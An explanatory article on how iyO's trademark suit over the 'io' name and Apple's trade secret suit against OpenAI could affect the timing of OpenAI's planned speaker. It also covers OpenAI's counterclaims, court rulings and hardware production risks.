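The launch date slipped well before Apple sued, so the lawsuit didn't cause that delay, though it could cause another. In 2025, AppleInsider gave the launch window as late 2026 or early 2027. The Irish Times' *Apple targets dozens of OpenAI employees with legal letters* (2026), a republished Financial Times story, reports that OpenAI had ruled out shipping in 2026 before Apple sued in July. The same story mentions several earlier problems, including privacy and the difficulty of finding powerful enough chips for a mass-market device.

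### Why OpenAI gave a court its launch date

The date became public through a lawsuit over a name. iyO, a start-up developing a $999 computer worn in the ear, sued OpenAI, io Products, Altman and Ive on June 9, 2025, less than three weeks after they announced the io merger. "IO" and "iyO" sound identical. iyO worried about what lawyers call reverse confusion, in which a large newcomer becomes so well known that customers think the smaller, older company is selling the newcomer's product.

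Judge Trina Thompson temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name io on June 20, 2025, and an appeals court upheld the ban that December. OpenAI had not sold anything called io, but the court held that trademark infringement doesn't require a sale, according to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Trademark Injunction Against OpenAI Company* (2025).

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI told Thompson that it had decided to drop the name anyway. It asked her to leave the temporary ban in place and postpone the next hearing from April to January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026). Welinder's shipping date supported that request, because a court has less reason to hurry if the product is a year away. So OpenAI had some incentive to give a late date, but Welinder's statement is still the best public evidence of the schedule.

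The filing also describes an early prototype as a screenless device meant to sit on a desk and work alongside a phone and a laptop, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops 'io' Branding for Planned AI Hardware*. This is one of the few descriptions of the hardware that doesn't rely on anonymous sources, but the prototype may have changed since.

Thompson refused the delay in March. She said OpenAI had shown a lack of diligence by asking for it more than six months after acquiring io, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning 'Io' Name* (2026).

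### What happened to the "io" name

On April 23, 2026, Thompson replaced the temporary ban with a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a party before trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the usual test. The party asking for an injunction must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't easily repair, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. If the hardship falls much more heavily on that party, serious questions about who should win can be enough instead of a likely win. Apple faces the same test in its own case.

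Thompson compared the names using eight factors and found that six favored iyO and two were neutral. iyO submitted a survey in which 62.3 percent of respondents confused the two names, or 24 percent after subtracting the confusion in a control group. OpenAI objected that the survey left out its own name and logo, which buyers would presumably see. It also pointed out that more than 35 percent of the respondents had household incomes under $50,000 and so were unlikely to buy a $999 device. Both criticisms are reasonable, but OpenAI had no survey of its own, and Thompson accepted iyO's survey at this early stage.

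She also doubted that OpenAI had given up the name for good. iyO had found that a company called Weynorth Limited had filed eight trademark applications for similar names, covering computer hardware. When iyO asked about them, OpenAI objected and didn't say whether it was connected to Weynorth. At the April hearing, OpenAI revealed that Weynorth's applications had been abandoned four days earlier. Thompson declined to consider this because it came too late.

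The injunction bars OpenAI from using any name confusingly similar to iyO's while the case continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026). It doesn't stop OpenAI from selling a speaker under another name. OpenAI says it has chosen one, and it had no packaging to reprint, so the ban should have almost no effect on the launch.

The rest of iyO's case could matter more. On March 13, 2026, iyO added trade secret claims and named Tan as a defendant, according to MacTech (2026). OpenAI asked the court to strike or dismiss the new complaint, and Thompson set a hearing for July 28. Her April order also set a December 4 deadline for gathering evidence and a December 17 conference on next steps. If the trade secret claims go ahead, iyO could ask for limits on the hardware itself. OpenAI would have a fairly good answer if the claims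 concern earpieces, since it has told the court that its first product won't go in the ear.

### What Apple would have to prove

Apple's case is about trade secrets, not names. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as an unpublished method for testing a circuit board. Under the federal law it is using, Apple must first show that its information meets this definition. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Apple's complaint describes at length its confidentiality agreements, access controls, training and procedures for departing staff, presumably to help show this.

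Apple must then show misappropriation, meaning that someone acquired the secret improperly, or disclosed or used it without permission while having reason to know where it came from. Downloading a file can therefore break the law even if nobody uses it. But Apple would struggle to get the speaker off the market without showing that OpenAI used a secret to design or make it.

Use is often the hardest part of a trade secret claim to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses this problem for AI companies, since it may be hard to tell from a model what went into it. Hardware is easier in some ways, because an expert can take a speaker apart and compare it with dated drawings. A manufacturing method is harder to trace because it may leave no sign in the finished product.

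Apple also can't claim the general skills its former engineers take to a new job, and another company can legally develop the same idea independently. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, says in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees isn't illegal in California. He adds that if employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI."

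OpenAI has already beaten a similar lawsuit from Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed it for the second time because asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). That reasoning should help OpenAI against Apple's complaints about job interviews, but it is less useful against Apple's claims about downloaded files and physical parts. A different judge is also hearing Apple's case.

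### What Apple accused OpenAI of

Apple filed its complaint on July 10, 2026, in federal court in San Jose. The case, *Apple v. Liu*, is named after Chang Liu, a former Apple electrical engineer who went to OpenAI. According to DW, the other defendants are Tan, io Products, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and for-profit company.

Apple alleges that Liu found he could still get into its network storage after he left, and told another engineer, Peng, that this was "so funny." He then allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a presentation about making and testing a type of circuit board. When Peng also left for OpenAI, Liu allegedly helped her copy files without alerting Apple's security team, according to Fortune (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reported in August that Apple says Liu got in through an authentication bug and accessed confidential hardware files over several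 weeks while developing devices for OpenAI.

Apple's complaint also accuses OpenAI of pushing former employees, and people it was trying to recruit, to reveal details of unreleased products. Apple says OpenAI used a document linked to Tan to coach new hires on avoiding the security checks in Apple's exit interviews, according to MacRumors' *Apple's OpenAI Lawsuit Threatens iPhone Rival Plans* (2026). These claims are more dangerous for OpenAI than Liu's alleged downloads because they suggest a company practice rather than one employee's misconduct. No court has decided whether any of them is true.

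### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI first said that it was "not aware of any evidence that this complaint has merit" (quoted in The Week's *Apple vs. OpenAI*). In a fuller response on August 3, 2026, *Apple is getting this wrong*, OpenAI denies having or wanting Apple's trade secrets and says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

OpenAI also published messages between Liu and his former colleagues. Liu's last day at Apple was January 22, 2026. Five days later, an Apple employee asked him to recall the plans for an unreleased project, and in March the same employee asked whom to contact about a technical detail. A third person in that conversation called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave.

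The messages support OpenAI's claim that Apple's own staff asked Liu for help after he left. They also make Apple's controls look rather loose, which could weaken its argument that it adequately protected its secrets. But they mostly show Liu giving information to Apple, whereas Apple accuses him of taking files for OpenAI. Helping former colleagues could explain why he looked at some files, but probably not why he would download a large collection.

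OpenAI also complains that Apple never raised the specific allegations before suing. In the emails OpenAI published, Apple's outside lawyer mistakenly thanked OpenAI's general counsel for a phone call that had been with somebody else. The emails also show that the general counsel received a message in February with the subject line "Former Apple Employees at OpenAI Retaining Non-public, Confidential, and Proprietary Information." OpenAI had therefore known about the general problem, though perhaps not the details, for more than four months when Apple sued.

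### What the judge said in October

Before asking for an injunction, Apple sent OpenAI five demands. OpenAI agreed to three, which covered stopping any use or disclosure of Apple's confidential information and preserving evidence. 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit* reports that OpenAI didn't agree to the other two, which were to let Apple inspect its devices and accounts and to search its own systems for Apple's information. So by August the companies mainly disagreed about how to check whether OpenAI was doing what it had agreed to do.

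Apple requested an injunction on August 3, arguing that each day without one let OpenAI work more of the stolen information into its hardware, which would make the harm harder to undo. OpenAI replied on August 31 that the dispute was "a mess of Apple's own making," according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026).

Judge Edward Davila made his first important decision in Apple's favor on October 13, when he ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster schedule. He called Apple's concerns about preserving some evidence "well-taken," according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026) reports that Apple also won testimony from OpenAI employees, though it didn't get everything it wanted. The order doesn't mean the judge thinks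 OpenAI stole anything.

At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. He was less keen on inspecting every device and account that might hold Apple's secrets, which he called a "huge ask." Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would inspect the devices and accounts of only a small number of employees, according to Claims Journal.

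During that hearing, OpenAI volunteered not to use the disputed information while the case continues. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reports that it also agreed to make forensic images (exact copies of everything stored on a device) for 14 employees. The images were the larger concession, because in August OpenAI had already accepted the ban on using the information. They could show whether someone opened an Apple file on the same afternoon that a drawing of the speaker changed.

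The full headline of AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) adds that OpenAI "seemingly admits" having them. That goes too far, because a company can promise not to use something while denying that it has it. Two weeks later, Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about employees' devices, their tools and the company's recruiting, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

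### Has a court ordered OpenAI to stop?

Apple said in a November statement that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information" (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple*). The October reports describe only a promise made in court. Both could be right, because judges often sign agreements like this one, which turns them into orders that a court can enforce with penalties. Davila could also have granted the injunction after the hearing.

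Apple's statement doesn't give the order's date or wording. Tsai and Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) relay the statement without quoting the order, so the order's exact terms are unclear.

Any court order would probably restrict the use of certain information, not the sale of the speaker. In August, Apple asked that OpenAI stop obtaining and using its secrets, return them and submit to inspections. OpenAI's promise also concerned information. California courts have issued similar orders. In April 2026, a federal judge barred one AI data company from using, disclosing or destroying information it had allegedly obtained from a rival by interviewing and hiring an employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026).

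A ban on using information can still affect a product. If OpenAI had designed a circuit board from an Apple file, it would have to stop building that board even if the order didn't mention speakers. Lowenstein Sandler warned that, depending on its scope, an injunction could "materially delay or disrupt" OpenAI's hardware program. OpenAI says it has nothing to remove.

### What OpenAI accuses Apple of

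On November 27, OpenAI filed its counterclaims, which are claims a defendant brings against the party suing it in the same case. *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (Pritchard, 2026) reports 12 counterclaims. They fall into three main groups, and the court has not ruled on any of them.

The allegation about suppliers is the most relevant to the launch. *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI accuses Apple of "coercing and threatening" companies that make hardware for both of them, and of demanding to know which of their employees work on OpenAI's projects. Apple can legitimately ask a supplier to keep Apple's confidential work separate from a competitor's, but threatening to take its business elsewhere if the supplier helps OpenAI would be harder to justify. The dispute will probably depend on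 what Apple told these companies, and the filing gives OpenAI's account of that.

OpenAI says Apple uses its contracts and exit procedures to "trap" employees who leave. According to Inquisitr, OpenAI argues in its filing that Apple has made it possible to accuse almost any departing employee of wrongdoing. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so OpenAI is essentially arguing that Apple has found another way to stop them. The messages OpenAI published give this some support because they show that nobody had fully disconnected a former employee's access and accounts, but they don't show that Apple did this on purpose.

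In the remaining group, OpenAI accuses Apple of taking its secrets. OpenAI says a worker who had left Apple for OpenAI, and then returned to Apple, sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. The files allegedly included images of unreleased hardware, manufacturing data and supplier information. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI also alleges that the worker presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. That would be much worse for Apple than if the files had stayed unread in a personal account.

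Pritchard also reports an accusation that Apple read a former engineer's iMessages. The messages OpenAI published in August show how this could happen. Liu let a former colleague stay signed in to Liu's iCloud account on a laptop to copy files, but suggested that the colleague sign out of iMessage because messages about Liu's new job might appear there. The colleague apologized and promised not to look at anything else.

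Apple said in October that its investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information, and that it had asked for details so it could keep searching. In November it called the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract" from its own case. Apple's criticism has some force because OpenAI first made the accusation about the files hours before the injunction hearing. But the accusation could still be true, and OpenAI's files would have the same legal protection as Apple's.

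### How a hardware launch slips

Hardware problems could delay the speaker by a few months, as could a court fight. Companies normally build a new device in several rounds, each larger and closer to the final version. Each round often takes a month or two, and engineers may have to return to an earlier round if they find a fault.

| Step | What happens | What could delay this speaker |
|---|---|---|
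| Engineering build | Engineers check that the parts work together | Heat, battery life, or a motor that disturbs the microphones |
| Design build | They test near-final units for drops, wear and radio performance | A late change to the metal casing, which can affect the antenna |
| Production trial | The factory makes units on the real assembly line | Too many units fail inspection |
| Approvals | Laboratories test the radio and the battery | A change to the radio that requires another test |
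| Volume production | The factory builds stock for the launch | Shortages of memory, workers or assembly lines |

Several features of OpenAI's speaker make these steps harder. The metal casing can block radio signals, the moving parts can wear out, and a camera, a battery and a loudspeaker must all fit into a device about the size of a hockey puck. LoveFrom is reportedly slow to make design changes, which would matter most during the design build, when one new curve in the casing could require new factory tools.

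A company normally can't sell a device with Wi-Fi in the United States until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves its radio. Testing and paperwork often take a few weeks. The FCC publishes its approvals but lets companies keep photographs confidential temporarily. An approval for an unfamiliar OpenAI device would be better evidence that a launch is near than another leak about its price.

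The schedule is also tight. Suppose OpenAI wants 300,000 speakers ready by March 1 and the factory can make 10,000 a day, six days a week. Production would take five weeks. Factories in China and Vietnam usually close for at least a week around Lunar New Year, which falls on February 6 in 2027, and air shipping could take another week, so production would have to start by about January 11. If OpenAI is still changing the casing in late December, March is probably too early, unless it launches with far fewer speakers.

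### Could Apple's suppliers slow it down?

OpenAI has relied on companies that already work for Apple. AppleInsider reported in 2025 that Luxshare, which assembles Apple products, had agreed to build at least one OpenAI device, and that OpenAI had approached another Apple supplier, Goertek, about speaker modules. Other reports have linked OpenAI to Foxconn. It is still unclear who will build the speaker, because OpenAI could have changed suppliers or given them different products.

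Using experienced suppliers saves OpenAI time because they already know how to make small metal devices with tight tolerances. But Apple is a much bigger customer. Luxshare has earned most of its revenue from a single customer, widely understood to be Apple. Its managers could worry about putting their best engineers on the first device from an Apple competitor, even without an explicit threat.

If Apple has pressured suppliers as OpenAI alleges, the effect could be gradual. A supplier might quote a higher price, offer an older production line or take three weeks to answer a question. OpenAI could look for another company, but a replacement would have to make its own tools and repeat much of the testing. Switching this close to the launch could easily delay it by several months.

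The lawsuit could slow OpenAI's own staff too. Gurman argued in July that it was damaging the company's hardware plans well before any ruling, according to MacRumors. By mid-July, Apple had sent legal letters to dozens of OpenAI employees, and engineers who have to find old messages for lawyers have less time to work on the hardware. Apple engineers considering a job offer from OpenAI now also have to consider that they might get a letter from Apple's lawyers.

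### No effect, a redesign or a sales ban

Apple's case would have no direct effect on the speaker if the design used nothing from the disputed files, or if the companies settled. Apple settled a similar case in 2024, having sued the chip start-up Rivos in 2022 over alleged theft of chip designs, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). That settlement involved a forensic examination of Rivos's systems, much like the inspections Apple wants from OpenAI.

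A redesign is the main legal risk before March. The delay would depend on what OpenAI had to replace.

| Outcome | What could cause it | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|
| No direct effect | No Apple secret in the speaker, or a settlement | None, apart from engineers' lost time |
| Small redesign | A test or factory procedure came from an Apple file | A few weeks |
| Large redesign | A circuit board, casing or important part came from one | Three to six months |
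| Sales ban | A court finds that the speaker depends on stolen secrets and that money isn't enough | Until OpenAI redesigns it or settles |

These delays are rough estimates. A new test procedure might not require any change to the speaker, but a new circuit board could require another design build and new radio tests. To avoid repeating the problem, OpenAI would need to give the work to engineers who had never seen the Apple file, which might be difficult because the team has hired so many people from Apple.

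Courts can also bar people from working on a project. In 2017, a judge ordered Uber to keep Anthony Levandowski off its laser sensor work because he was accused of taking files from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Uber's self-driving program continued, and Uber settled in 2018 by giving Waymo stock worth about $245 million. Apple's five demands didn't include removing anyone from the speaker project, but a similar order covering Tan shortly before the launch would probably hurt OpenAI more than having to delete some files.

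A sales ban is possible but unlikely before the earliest shipping date. Apple hasn't yet shown in court that the speaker contains any of its secrets, and Davila has been cautious even about inspections. The clearest warning for OpenAI is a 2021 case in which the US International Trade Commission (ITC) banned imports of many of SK Innovation's electric-car batteries for ten years because it found that the company had misappropriated LG's trade secrets. Two months later, SK agreed to pay LG $1.8 billion, and the ban never took full effect. Apple could bring a similar case if OpenAI has the speaker assembled abroad, but the ITC usually takes more than a year to decide.

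Ordinary problems in building a first device are therefore more likely than a ruling in Apple's lawsuit to delay the launch past March. A delay to the summer of 2027 would be normal for a new hardware team, even without the lawsuit.

Faisal reports that the trial will begin in July 2027. If that date holds and OpenAI ships in March, the speaker will have been on sale for about four months by then. Apple could then ask for a share of the revenue from speakers already sold, as well as limits on future sales. If a court awarded it 5 percent of a $350 price, OpenAI would owe $17.50 per speaker. Under the earlier cost assumptions, that would raise the share of buyers who must become new subscribers for OpenAI to break even only from 22 to about 24 percent. For willful and malicious theft, the court could add up to twice the damages, bringing the total to as much as $52.50 per speaker and the break-even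 share to about 29 percent.
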